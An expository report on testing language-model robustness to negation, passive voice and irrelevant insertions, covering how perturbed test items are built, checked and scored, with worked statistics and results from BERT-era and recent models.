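# Negation, Passive Voice and Irrelevant Insertions as Tests of Language Model Robustness

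## The sentence changes and what a correct answer should do

To test a language model's robustness, a researcher makes a small, controlled change to a sentence (a perturbation) and checks how it affects the model's answer. If the perturbation is label-changing, meaning that it changes the correct answer, the model's answer should change to match; if it is label-preserving, the model's answer should stay the same. Researchers have long used three types of perturbation: adding a negation, rewriting an active sentence in the passive voice, and inserting a clause irrelevant to the question.

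A language model is a program that computes how likely each word or word fragment is to come next in a text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next a little more probable. A chat assistant writes its replies by predicting one word after another. Some older models, such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, instead fill in blanks, and researchers turn them into classifiers by training them further on labelled examples (fine-tuning).

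Nothing in that procedure refers directly to meaning. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) starts from this point and argues that models learn from language, not ideas, so they may answer differently when the same idea is worded differently. It also records the opposite fault, in which models respond too little to the prompt and do well even when the instructions are irrelevant or misleading. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) treats such faults as errors of generalisation, in which a model applies a textual pattern too broadly or fails to apply a fact it has learned to a paraphrase.

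A surface pattern here is any feature of the wording that correlates with an answer but does not determine it, such as the presence of "not", the order of two names, or the number of words a question shares with a passage. Meaning is what has to be true for the sentence to be true, including who did what to whom. Neither term implies anything about consciousness. A model follows meaning to the extent that its answers change when the truth conditions of the text change and stay the same when only the wording changes. In most ordinary text, surface patterns and meaning usually lead to the same answer, so average scores cannot show which one a model follows. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) points out that a model relying on superficial cues can do well if those cues predict the answer most of the time.

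People often reword things without trying to trick anyone. One customer writes "The courier lost my parcel", another writes "My parcel was lost by the courier", and a third mentions the weather first. If a model's answer depends on the wording, its test score holds only for the phrasings in the test. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) warned that such scores can overstate real performance, since test data usually contain the same biases as the training data. These failures also affect security. A program that acts on instructions and misses the "not" in "Do not delete the backups" destroys data even if nobody is attacking it. A moderation filter that stops a threat in the active voice but passes the same threat in the passive can miss threats from people who aren't trying to evade it, and evading it takes no technical skill. Fluent rewordings are also harder to notice in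 a log than scrambled letters, and *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) found them more damaging than flipped letters across models from BERT to GPT-5.

### The tasks

These tests need questions with checkable answers, and most of those come from a few standard tasks. In sentiment analysis, the model labels a text, such as a film review, as positive or negative. In coreference resolution, it identifies who or what a pronoun refers to. In "Tony helped Jeff as he needed help", for example, "he" is Jeff. In reading comprehension, it answers questions about a passage. The best-known collection of these, SQuAD, has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. A later version adds questions that can't be answered from the paragraph.

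Natural language inference (NLI) asks a model to assign one of three labels to a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The pair is an entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, a contradiction if it must then be false, and neutral if it could be either. Annotators usually go by what an ordinary reader would infer, which is looser than proof. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) gives the premise "She didn't promise to help him". The hypothesis "She promised to help him" contradicts it. In "She promised not to help him", the negation applies to helping instead of promising. That hypothesis is neutral, because someone who made no promise to help may or may not have promised not to.

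### Negation

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the parts of a negated sentence. In "She did not go to the movies, but went to the theater instead", the cue is "not" and the negated event is "go". The scope is the part of the sentence that the negation applies to. Here it covers the trip to the movies and ends before "but".

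Negation insertion adds a negation cue to a sentence, and the choice of cue matters. Otmakhova and colleagues start from "They were afraid of the robots" and derive five versions. Verbal negation attaches "not" to the verb: "They were not afraid of the robots." Absolute negation rules out every case ("afraid of none of the robots"), while approximate negation allows a few ("seldom afraid"). Lexical negation replaces "afraid" with a word of opposite meaning, here "fearless". Linguists call negation affixal when a prefix or suffix such as "un-" or "-less" expresses it. Double negation, "not unafraid", means nearly the same as the original.

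The presence of a negative word is a poor guide to whether a sentence has a negative meaning. "I have no doubt that we will reach our goal", an example in *Generating Diverse Negations from Affirmative Sentences* (2024), contains "no" but expresses strong confidence. Petcu and colleagues list verbs such as "refuse", "deny" and "lack", which are negative without a separate cue. They also include exclusion, as in a search for films with Tom Hanks "besides Forrest Gump". That query excludes Forrest Gump from the results without denying that Tom Hanks is in it.

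The scope of a negation, meaning the part of the sentence it applies to, causes more trouble than vocabulary. In "They saw not one but three dolphins", from Truong and colleagues, "not" negates only "one", and they did see dolphins. In "Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed", she did feel betrayed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) gives a pair of sentences that differ only in word order. "With no job will I be happy" means that no job would make the speaker happy, while "With no job I will be happy" means that the speaker will be happy unemployed. A model that ignores word order cannot tell them apart. Scope can also be ambiguous. "Everybody didn't leave" can mean that nobody left or that some people stayed, so it has no correct answer as a test item unless the context supplies one.

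Opposites also differ in strength. Two statements are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true, like "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting". They are contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) gives the example of "He is happy" and "He is sad". "Good" and "bad" are also contraries, because a film can be neither, so "The film was not good" strictly allows that the film was passable. But the entry describes a widespread tendency to strengthen a contradictory into a contrary, so readers usually take "not good" to mean "bad".

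The same distinction explains why two negatives need not cancel. On the analysis that Tessler and Franke (2020) trace back to Aristotle, "not" forms a contradictory and "un-" a contrary. "Unhappy" covers only people at the low end of the scale, and "not unhappy" covers everyone else, both the happy and those in the middle. "She is happy" therefore entails "She is not unhappy", but the reverse inference is neutral. A test writer who followed propositional logic, where two negations cancel, would wrongly label the reverse inference as entailment.

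The correct label after a negation depends on the sentence and on which labels are available. With two labels, "not good" counts as negative. When neutral is also an option, Ribeiro and colleagues accept either positive or neutral for "The food is not poor". They label "This aircraft is not private" neutral, as it would be without "not". Adding "not" therefore changes the correct label in many items but not in all.

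### Voice and roles

In "Billy beat Tommy", the thematic roles are agent for Billy, who does the beating, and patient for Tommy, who undergoes it. Voice transformation turns this into "Tommy was beaten by Billy", an example from the table of changes that Otmakhova and colleagues use. This makes Tommy the grammatical subject without changing the roles. "Tommy beat Billy" also puts Tommy first, but it reverses the roles, so a different person has won.

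A model that takes the first name in a sentence as the agent will interpret "Billy beat Tommy" correctly but get the passive, "Tommy was beaten by Billy," wrong. Most English sentences are active, so this shortcut usually works. To detect it, a test needs both the passive and the reversed active, "Tommy beat Billy." Ribeiro and colleagues build question pairs along these lines. "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" are the same question, so a model that treats every passive as a new question gets this pair wrong. "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" are different questions, although the names stay in order and the wording hardly changes. A model that treats every passive as a paraphrase will wrongly judge them to be the same.

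Swapping names and switching to the passive do not have guaranteed effects. Swapping two names doesn't change the meaning when the relation is symmetric. For example, if Nicole is related to Heather, Heather is related to Nicole. A passive sentence may also drop the agent. "Tommy was beaten" is grammatical, but it leaves the question "Who beat Tommy?" with no answer in the text, so this short passive does not count as a voice transformation for that question.

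### Irrelevant insertions

An irrelevant insertion is an added clause or sentence that does not change the correct answer. It can be a plain aside, such as a remark about the weather in a complaint about a parcel, or a decoy that resembles the question but does not answer it. Jia and Liang used a paragraph about the Super Bowl and a question asking which quarterback played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The correct answer was John Elway. When they added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, one 2017 system changed its answer from Elway to Dean.

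Whether an inserted sentence is irrelevant depends on the question. The sentence about Jeff Dean would change the answer if the question were how many quarterbacks appear in the paragraph. Jia and Liang therefore require that every insertion not contradict the original answer and that a human reader still judge that answer correct.

### Two requirements and two errors

Let x be the original input, T(x) the input after the change, and f(x) the model's answer to x. For a label-preserving change the requirement is

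f(T(x)) = f(x)

and for a label-changing change it is

f(T(x)) = g(f(x))

where g is a rule that turns the old correct answer into the new one. In two-way sentiment analysis with a negated verdict, g swaps positive and negative. In NLI with a fully negated hypothesis, g swaps entailment and contradiction and leaves neutral alone.

Sometimes the old label and the edit are not enough to determine the new label. "The dog is asleep" entails both "An animal is asleep" and "The dog is not awake". If the premise becomes "The dog is not asleep", the first pair becomes neutral, because some other animal may be sleeping, while the second becomes a contradiction. A person then has to work out the new answer for each item, or the researcher has to accept a weaker requirement. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) uses a weaker requirement. It changes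 "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" to "Who betrayed the monks in Italy?" and counts an error if the model keeps its old answer with even higher probability. Ribeiro and colleagues sometimes restrict only the direction in which a prediction can change. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet must not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

Both equations compare the model's answers with each other, not with the correct labels. A model that labels "The film was good" negative and "The film was not good" positive therefore satisfies the second equation. Researchers can run such tests on unlabelled text, but a pass is weak evidence unless the first answer was right. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) start only from inputs that the model classifies correctly.

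A model is undersensitive if it keeps its answer when the relevant meaning has changed, and oversensitive if it changes its answer when the relevant meaning has stayed the same. With more than two labels, a model can also make an error that fits neither term, such as switching from entailment to neutral when the correct answer is now contradiction.

Terminology varies between papers. Chen and colleagues call an input that exposes oversensitivity "fickle" and one that exposes undersensitivity "obstinate". Jia and Liang attribute failures on their decoy sentences to "overstability", meaning that the model fails to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. This report classes those failures as oversensitivity, even though "overstability" sounds like undersensitivity, because the model changes its answer to the whole input when it should not.

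### The older notion of robustness

For years most researchers tested only the first equation, and only for small word substitutions. The idea came from image recognition, where a tiny change to the pixels cannot alter what a picture shows. To apply it to text, researchers represent each word as a list of numbers (an embedding), so that words from similar contexts lie close together. A model is then robust at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within a small distance ε of x.

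La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that this definition fits language badly. Robustness around "the movie was good" covers "the film was nice" but not "an enjoyable thriller", which shares no word with the original. "Good" and "bad" also occur in similar contexts and often lie close together in the embedding, so the region in which the answer must not change can include a review with the opposite verdict, and a model that meets the definition there gets one of the two reviews wrong.

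Their alternative, semantic robustness, replaces the distance with a linguistic rule. The rule for simple negation turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", "a bad film" or "it is false that the movie is good". If p is the model's accuracy on the original task and p′ its accuracy on the sentences that the rule generates, the model is robust to the rule when the average of p′ is at least p − τ, for some small tolerance τ. The model has to stay correct after the change, so under negation its answers have to change. Because the definition uses averages, new errors could be hidden by an equal number of new correct answers. Otmakhova and colleagues apply the same idea to each pair of original and changed sentences, where the prediction should change when, and only when, the label does.

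I find the case for the wider notion hard to resist, for a simple reason.

A program that answers "positive" to every review satisfies the older definition at every x and for any ε. Invariance is useful only if the model must also change its answer when the meaning changes. Training for one can worsen the other. Chen and colleagues found in 2022 that training BERT and RoBERTa to be stable under synonyms made them miss more antonyms.

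### Three models and four reviews

Suppose three sentiment models label film reviews, and all three are always correct on reviews without the word "not". Model A deletes every "not" and labels what remains. Model B does the same, then reverses its answer if the review contained a "not" anywhere. Model C identifies what each "not" applies to. The original reviews are "The film was good" and, for the passive test, "The whole audience enjoyed the film". All three models correctly label both as positive.

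| Change | Review after the change | Correct answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated verdict | The film was not good. | negative | positive (wrong) | negative | negative |
| "Not" in a side clause | The film, which I did not see in a cinema, was good. | positive | positive | negative (wrong) | positive |
| Passive | The film was enjoyed by the whole audience. | positive | positive | positive | positive |
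| Irrelevant sentence | The film was good. The cinema is next to a bank. | positive | positive | positive | positive |

Only A, which is undersensitive, fails the negated verdict, and only B, which is oversensitive, fails the side clause. No single item can separate all three models, because an item marked right or wrong sorts them into two groups at most. The total score doesn't separate A from B either, since both get three out of four despite having opposite faults.

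Small differences in wording determine what an item can detect. If "The cinema does not sell popcorn" replaces the sentence about the bank, B also fails the irrelevant insertion. If "Nobody enjoyed the film" replaces the negated verdict, A passes because there is no "not" to delete. On "The film, which I did not see in a cinema, was not good", B gives the right answer by luck. A's column in the table also matches the output of a program that always answers "positive". Telling the two apart requires a review that was negative to begin with, such as "The film was bad".

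Even C's perfect column does not show that C tracks the scope of "not". A model that reverses its answer only when "not" stands directly before an adjective would give the same answers on all four reviews. The sentence "I do not think the film was good" would distinguish that model from one that tracks scope, because "not" stands before "think" but the verdict is still negative.

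## How altered test sentences are made, checked and scored

Testing a language model requires hundreds of sentence pairs, each made up of an original and an altered version. The edit should change only the feature under test, the new sentence should still read as normal English, and the recorded answer must be right for the new wording. These conditions are easy to break when producing pairs in bulk. Researchers write the pairs by hand or generate them with templates, grammar rules or another language model.

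### Templates

A template is a sentence with gaps. In CheckList, a testing tool Ribeiro and colleagues released in 2020, a user might write "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" and list fillers for each gap, such as "didn't" and "can't say I" for the negation, "love" and "like" for the verb, and "food", "flight" and "service" for the noun. The program combines the fillers in every possible way, which here gives twelve sentences. All are negative, so nobody has to label them one by one. Users who run out of fillers can blank out a word ("I really ___ the flight") and have RoBERTa suggest replacements. Its suggestions for that gap include both "enjoyed" and "regret", so the user still has to sort them.

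These simple sentences revealed faults that ordinary test data had missed. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. On SST-2 sentences containing a negation, they scored 91.5% and 93.9%. On template sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed on 84.8% and RoBERTa on 7.2%. Google's commercial sentiment service, which the team queried in November 2019, failed on 90.4% of the same sentences.

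Something other than the feature under test can cause a high failure rate on a template. BERT and RoBERTa failed on 98.4% and 95.4% of negated neutral sentences such as "This aircraft is not private", but they also failed on 94.6% and 81.8% of neutral sentences with no negation, such as "The company is Australian". SST-2 has only positive and negative labels, and the researchers counted any probability of "positive" between one third and two thirds as neutral. The models' predictions rarely fell in that range with or without "not", so negation itself accounts for only a few points of BERT's failure rate.

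Templates also make a test look larger than it is, because sentences from one template are close copies of each other. In a study with 18 practitioners, those who had CheckList's templates wrote an average of 13.5 tests in two hours, with 198 sentences per test. Those without any help wrote 5.8 tests with 7.3 sentences each. The template group found 6.2 bugs that they rated worth fixing, compared with 2.2 for the group without help, partly because more varied fillers catch failures that a few sentences miss. But a 100% failure rate on 198 sentences from one template shows one weakness, not how the model handles other constructions.

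### Grammar rules over a parsed sentence

A program that edits human-written sentences has to find where to make each change. A parser helps by marking each word's part of speech and the word it depends on. A rule for verbal negation can then locate the main verb and put "not" after its auxiliary, or add "did not" if there is no auxiliary. Without the parse, a program might put "not" after the first auxiliary it finds, turning "The man who was sleeping snored" into "The man who was not sleeping snored", which does not negate "snored". A rule for the passive moves the object to the front, makes the verb passive and puts the old subject after "by".

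Fixed rules give monotonous results and break on complicated sentences. NegVerse, the system in *Generating Diverse Negations from Affirmative Sentences*, therefore uses the parse only to choose where a negation could go. It blanks out a word there, or the whole phrase that depends on the word, and GPT-2 fills the blank. A filter then drops duplicates and outputs that differ too much from the original, and a separate classifier checks for a negation cue. From "They were cooking dinner and serving it to their guests", NegVerse produces "They weren't cooking dinner and serving it to their guests", which forms a clean minimal pair with the original. It also produces a version beginning "They didn't care for cooking dinner", which adds an attitude absent from the original. For the same sentence, an older generator, Polyjuice, wrote "They cook in the kitchen and not the dining room", which contains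 "not" but doesn't negate the cooking. Neither the filter nor the classifier supplies the correct answer for the altered sentence.

Parsers also make mistakes, so a rule that relies on a parse to move or negate a phrase will sometimes build the wrong sentence, and nothing in the output will show the error. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) tested a parser that scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark. They gave it pairs such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and "They demanded talks with great urgency", where the "with" phrase describes the talks in the first sentence and the demanding in the second. The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of 150 pairs.

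### Edits by experts

Gardner and colleagues have experts write the edits, mostly the researchers who built the dataset. A contrast set consists of an original test item x and a few altered versions x′ that lie close to it, usually with a different correct answer. Formally, "close" means d(x, x′) < ε for some distance d, but in practice the experts use their own judgment. They work without looking at any model's answers, because picking edits that fool one model would tailor the test to that model's quirks. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, so a thousand would take roughly 17 to 50 hours. The parsing examples took about 15 minutes each.

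On each of ten datasets, models at or near the state of the art in 2020 scored lower on the edited items than on the originals. BERT fell from 93.8% to 84.2% on film reviews from IMDb, and a model for DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, fell from 79.9 to 54.2. To check whether the edited items were simply harder, team members who hadn't written them answered some of the test items. They scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, which rules out that explanation for IMDb. On Quoref, a set of questions about who a pronoun refers to, the human score dropped by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so harder items may explain part of the model's loss there.

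Expert edits often change more than a single "not" would. In one IMDb pair, the "promising" premise becomes "perfect", the gags go from "copious" to "hilarious", and a film that "fails miserably" to connect with its audience now creates a deep connection. If a model gets the new version wrong, it is unclear which change caused the error. Gardner and colleagues also warn that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. They can show that a model fails on sentences close to a test item, but experts write only a few of the many possible variants, and a model may pass those and fail the rest.

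### Edits by a language model

FLUKE, the framework by Otmakhova and colleagues, uses GPT-4o to write the altered sentences and people to check them. Each prompt describes one change, gives examples and includes the text to alter. One item for coreference resolution reads "Joe raced against Steven because he thought it would be easy". When asked to insert a compound word without changing the pronoun, GPT-4o replaced "easy" with "a no-brainer". For negation, the researchers divided the requests among verbal, absolute, approximate, lexical and double forms, because the model might otherwise use only "not". They then computed the Levenshtein distance between the old and new texts, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other, and discarded items that had changed more than expected.

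Paid annotators on the crowdwork site Prolific did the remaining work in two stages. In the first, four people per item judged whether the text had the intended change and still made sense. Control questions screened out careless annotators. A majority accepted 76% of GPT-4o's passives, 73% of its negations and 59% of its role swaps.

In the second stage, annotators answered the task question for the new text without seeing the old label. They could also choose "Neutral" or "Not sure", and the researchers removed items that received those answers, treating them as unsolvable. Negation changed the correct label in 53% of the sentiment items, 49% of the coreference items and 41% of the items in a task about contradictions in dialogue, so automatically flipping every label would have mislabelled about half the items.

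Throwing out unclear items removes reviews like "not good but passable", so the test covers only the clearer negations. Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57 for negated coreference items and 0.39 for negated dialogues (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance). Otmakhova and colleagues think the measure suits their set-up badly because different people rated different items. Still, any wrong label that got through would make a correct answer look like a failure or hide a real failure.

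These checks cost 7,233 euros and left about 100 items per change and task. The researchers used a cheaper procedure for two tasks in which the model writes out its answer, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and instruction following (IFEval). They dropped the first stage, used only the kinds of change that had earlier been accepted more than 70% of the time, and checked for themselves that the items were solvable and the new answers correct. One problem describes a class of 12 boys and 12 girls in which one third of the girls and one fourth of the boys are on the varsity team, and asks how many students are not. The answer is 17. With "are not on varsity" in the premise, the answer becomes 7, and the researchers kept the item with the new answer. They rejected a problem in which "blue birds" had become "sprat birds", because no one can tell whether a sprat bird is blue. They also rejected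 a change that turned an instruction to avoid capital letters into one to avoid capital letters and punctuation, which is harder. The category labels are loose here. One "negation" in IFEval changes "less than 10" words in capitals to "more than 10", without using a negating word.

#### One model as writer and subject

GPT-4o was also tested on edits it had helped to write, which could bias its score. To check for this, Otmakhova and colleagues compared the share of GPT-4o's edits that annotators had accepted with GPT-4o's robustness to each kind of change. The correlation was low and not statistically significant. For example, GPT-4o was good at writing dialect and changing place names but not very robust to these changes, while it was bad at writing compounds but fairly robust to them.

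This result shows that skill at writing a change does not predict skill at handling it, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o handles its own sentences more easily than another model would. To find out, researchers would need to have a second model make the same changes to the same items, then test both models on both versions. The annotators also filtered out edits that GPT-4o could not write properly, so it was never tested on them.

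#### Replacing the human checks

Newer tools try to automate the checks too. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses an NLI model and accepts an edit x′ only if

min(P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x)) > τ

for a chosen threshold τ. Both directions matter. "The film was good but long" entails "The film was good", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the check catches the lost information. It can only approve label-preserving changes, and it relies on an NLI model to notice a stray "not", which is one of the abilities under test in this field.

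Tran (2026), in *perturber*, describes a library of 68 ready-made edits and uses Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether each edited sentence keeps its meaning. On average, the judge found the same meaning in 67% of pairs for edits meant to preserve it and 15% for edits meant to change the content, so its verdicts help distinguish the two kinds of edit. Individual verdicts are unreliable, however. In a worked example, the judge accepted a question starting "Why did the capital of France" as equivalent to "What is the capital of France".

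### Testing without an answer key

Metamorphic testing goes further and does without the correct answers altogether. Software engineers devised it for programs whose right output nobody knows in advance. Suppose a program squares numbers. Without knowing the square of 4,817, a tester can still run the program on 4,817 and on −4,817 and report a fault if the results differ. In general, a metamorphic relation says that if the inputs stand in relation Rᵢ, the outputs must stand in relation Rₒ:

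Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

The previous section's requirements for label-preserving and label-changing edits are metamorphic relations. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 of these relations from 44 papers. Most require the output to stay equivalent. One for NLI requires the label to become the opposite when a tester negates the hypothesis.

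That relation fails on neutral items, because negation doesn't change their label. Given the premise "A man is playing a guitar", both "The man is in a band" and "The man is not in a band" are neutral, so a model that correctly answers "neutral" to both breaks the relation. In a set with equal numbers of the three labels, a perfect model would fail on a third of the items.

Scope causes a second exception. "Two dogs are running" entails "Some dogs are running". Adding "not" after the verb changes the hypothesis to "Some dogs are not running", which is neutral because the premise gives no information about other dogs. The full negation of the hypothesis is "No dogs are running".

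A tester can fix the relation by negating the whole hypothesis and applying the check only where the model's first answer was entailment or contradiction. Any violation is then a real inconsistency, whatever the true label, because a premise that entails a statement must contradict its negation. However, a model that always answers "neutral" never triggers the check, so it shows no violations.

The output relation also has to suit the kind of output. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (2026) replaces "good" with "great" and requires the same prediction. That is reasonable when the model returns only a label such as "positive", but a model that returns a score should arguably return a higher one for "great". Manino, Rozanova and colleagues (2022), in *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models*, compare the scores of two source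 texts. If a model rates review 1 above review 2, it must still do so after a tester adds the same sentence to both. They formed more than 112 million pairs from 10,605 film reviews, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa broke the relation in at most 10% of cases, whichever sentence was added. Yet the model rated a review calling a film a "wretched work" as positive, and none of the violations involved that review.

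Cho and colleagues used 36 relations to run about 560,000 tests in total on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. In natural language inference, 82% of the tests passed, but the model's answer to the original item was wrong in more than a quarter of those passes.

Failures need checking as well. The overall failure rate was 18%, but when the researchers checked 967 failures by hand, only 62% were real model errors. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed too much or too little. Tests that added a negation and expected a different answer failed 27% of the time across four tasks, and tests that changed the voice failed 15% of the time. Both figures probably overstate the models' error rates.

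### Scoring the pairs

Where correct labels exist for both versions, each pair has one of four outcomes. Suppose a model answers 100 items before and after a change, with these results:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong before | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The change broke ten items and repaired four. The accuracy drop is the difference between the two accuracies, (10 − 4)/100, or 6 points. Pair consistency is the share of pairs with both versions right, here 80%. The unrobustness score U that Otmakhova and colleagues use is the share with exactly one version right:

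U = (100/N) × Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|

Here N is the number of pairs, oᵢ is 1 if the model gets original item i right and 0 if not, and mᵢ is defined the same way for the altered item. In the example, U is (10 + 4)/100, or 14%.

U includes the repairs because a model that gets an item right only after a rewording still depends on the wording. Breaks and repairs cancel out in the accuracy drop, so it can hide many changed answers. Tran reports that swapping easily confused words in school science questions left each model's accuracy almost unchanged, although around fifty of its answers changed. U ignores the six items that were wrong both times, and a model that is always wrong gets a perfect U of zero, so U needs to be reported with accuracy.

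In tasks with two labels, U combines oversensitivity on items whose label the edit preserves with undersensitivity on items whose label it changes, although these two faults are easy to separate. A program that gives the same answer to everything gets exactly one version right whenever the label changes, so its U equals the share of labels that changed. For FLUKE's negated sentiment items, that share is about 53%, and a model that ignored every negation would have the same U. A U of 25% on these items is poor, but it is less than half that level.

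Pair consistency can reveal the same pattern. In the IMDb contrast sets, each original review is paired with one edited version. BERT scored 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the edited versions, and got both right in 77.8% of pairs. Given those accuracies, consistency could range from 78.0%, if BERT never got both versions wrong, to 84.2%, if its errors overlapped as much as possible. The result is slightly below this range because the 93.8% comes from the full test set. BERT was therefore almost never wrong on both versions, and when it failed, it mostly gave the same verdict to a review and its opposite. Consistency also falls as sets get larger, because one error makes the whole set count as wrong, so scores from sets of two and sets of five are not comparable.

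#### Could the drop be chance?

McNemar's test asks whether breaks outnumber repairs by more than luck would explain. It leaves out the 86 pairs in the example whose outcome stayed the same. If the edit made items neither harder nor easier, each of the other 14 would be as likely to be a repair as a break, like 14 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of 10 or more breaks is

(1001 + 364 + 91 + 14 + 1)/2¹⁴ = 1471/16384 ≈ 0.09

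Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.18, so a fall from 90% to 84% on 100 items is weak evidence that the change did harm. With 14 changed outcomes, the p-value would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if at least 12 were breaks, a drop of at least 10 points. The same proportions on 1,000 items would give a p-value below one in a million.

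The test compares only the number of breaks with the number of repairs. If there are 25 of each, p is 1 and accuracy stays the same, even though half the outcomes have changed.

### The noise floor

Half of the outcomes could also change without an edit. Chat models usually pick each word at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A model asked the same question twice may therefore be right once and wrong once, and that difference would count as unrobustness under U.

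Suppose a model gets an item right with probability p on each run, independently of other runs. It is right and then wrong with probability p(1 − p), and wrong and then right with probability (1 − p)p. If the edit has no effect, the expected U is the sum:

U₀ = 2p(1 − p)

At p = 0.95 this is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%. At p = 0.9 it is 18%, which is more than the 14% in the worked example, so a model that doesn't react to the edit at all could produce that whole result.

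Accuracy alone doesn't fix the floor, however, because items differ. If a model is always right on 95 items and always wrong on the other 5, its accuracy is 95% and its floor is zero. In general, if the probabilities have mean p̄ and variance V across items, then

U₀ = 2p̄(1 − p̄) − 2V

and V can't be read off a single run. To find the floor, a researcher has to run the unchanged items again and compute U between the two runs. Tran's library includes an edit that returns the text exactly as it was, for use as such a control.

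Repeating the altered items as well lets researchers subtract the noise exactly. Let p and q be the probabilities that the model answers an item correctly before and after the edit. The expected U between the versions is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and the average floor of the two versions is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). The difference is (p − q)², which is zero only if the edit does not change how often the model is right. An item on which accuracy falls from 95% to 65% contributes 0.09.

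The noise is large in practice. Cho and colleagues took all 99,099 tests that had failed on the first run and ran each nine more times. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, and 38% failed in five or fewer. They conclude that inconsistency is not a major concern, because most failures recurred in a majority of runs. That conclusion seems too generous. They reran only the failures, so the study doesn't show how many tests that passed the first time would have failed on a rerun.

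FLUKE's comparison of reasoning models with others has this problem. Otmakhova and colleagues ran GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 at temperature 1, the default for those models, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness. One task requires marking the names of people, places and so on. Answers in this task can be partly right, so U is the average size of the change in score. R1's U was between 8.2% and 15.2% for sixteen of the seventeen kinds of change, while Llama 3.1's went as low as 1.0%. Random sampling would raise U for every kind of change, however mild, but the higher values could also mean that R1 really is more fragile, as the researchers suggest. Their formula cannot separate these explanations because it compares only one run with one other run.

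### What a hundred items can show

Even without sampling noise, a set of 100 items gives an imprecise estimate. A U of 14% has a 95% confidence interval from 8.5% to 22.1%. If the true floor were 9.5%, a result of 14% or more would still occur about 9% of the time. Two separate sets of 100 with a U of 10% and 20% are only just distinguishable. A researcher would need about 300 items for an 80% chance of detecting the six-point drop in the worked example with McNemar's test.

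Sets of this size can establish big effects, such as a U of 30% on negation against 2% on spelling, but they can't rank models that differ by three or four points. Multiple comparisons add to the problem. FLUKE reports a U for each combination of seventeen changes and eight models in each classification task, or 136 values per task. If none of the changes had any effect, testing each value at the 0.05 level would still produce about seven significant results by chance.

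## Experiments where models complete or answer negated sentences

The oldest negation tests for language models need no labels or extra training. A researcher cuts a sentence off after "not" and checks which words the model ranks as most likely to come next. BERT was trained to fill in blanks, so these tests can use the released model unchanged.

### Fill-in tests on BERT

*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) uses LAMA, a collection of factual statements with one word missing, which other researchers had built to measure how many facts a model can recall. Kassner and Schütze negated each template or question by hand, producing 42,867 negated sentences, and compared each model's predictions with and without the negation. They tested Transformer-XL, two versions of ELMo and two sizes of BERT, all released in 2018 or 2019.

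BERT-large ranked "fly" first for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___". It completed "A beagle is not a type of ___" with "dog". On the two largest groups of facts, which together contain about 33,000 sentences, its top prediction stayed the same after negation in 45.0% and 54.2% of cases. For the version of ELMo trained on more text, the figures were 89.4% and 80.5%.

Adding "not" hardly changed the full rankings of candidate words either. To check whether any two similar sentences would produce similar rankings, Kassner and Schütze also compared pairs such as "Einstein born in ___" and "Newton born in ___". In all but two groups of facts, changing the person altered BERT-large's ranking more than adding "not" did.

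These models got many of the facts in LAMA wrong. If a model wrongly completes "Newton was born in ___" with "Paris", it makes a true statement when it repeats "Paris" in "Newton was not born in ___". The overlap figures therefore mix false statements with true ones. The models also had to give an answer every time. Some of BERT's changed answers were sensible. For example, it correctly completed "Lexus is owned by ___" with "Toyota" and completed the negated version with "Ferrari".

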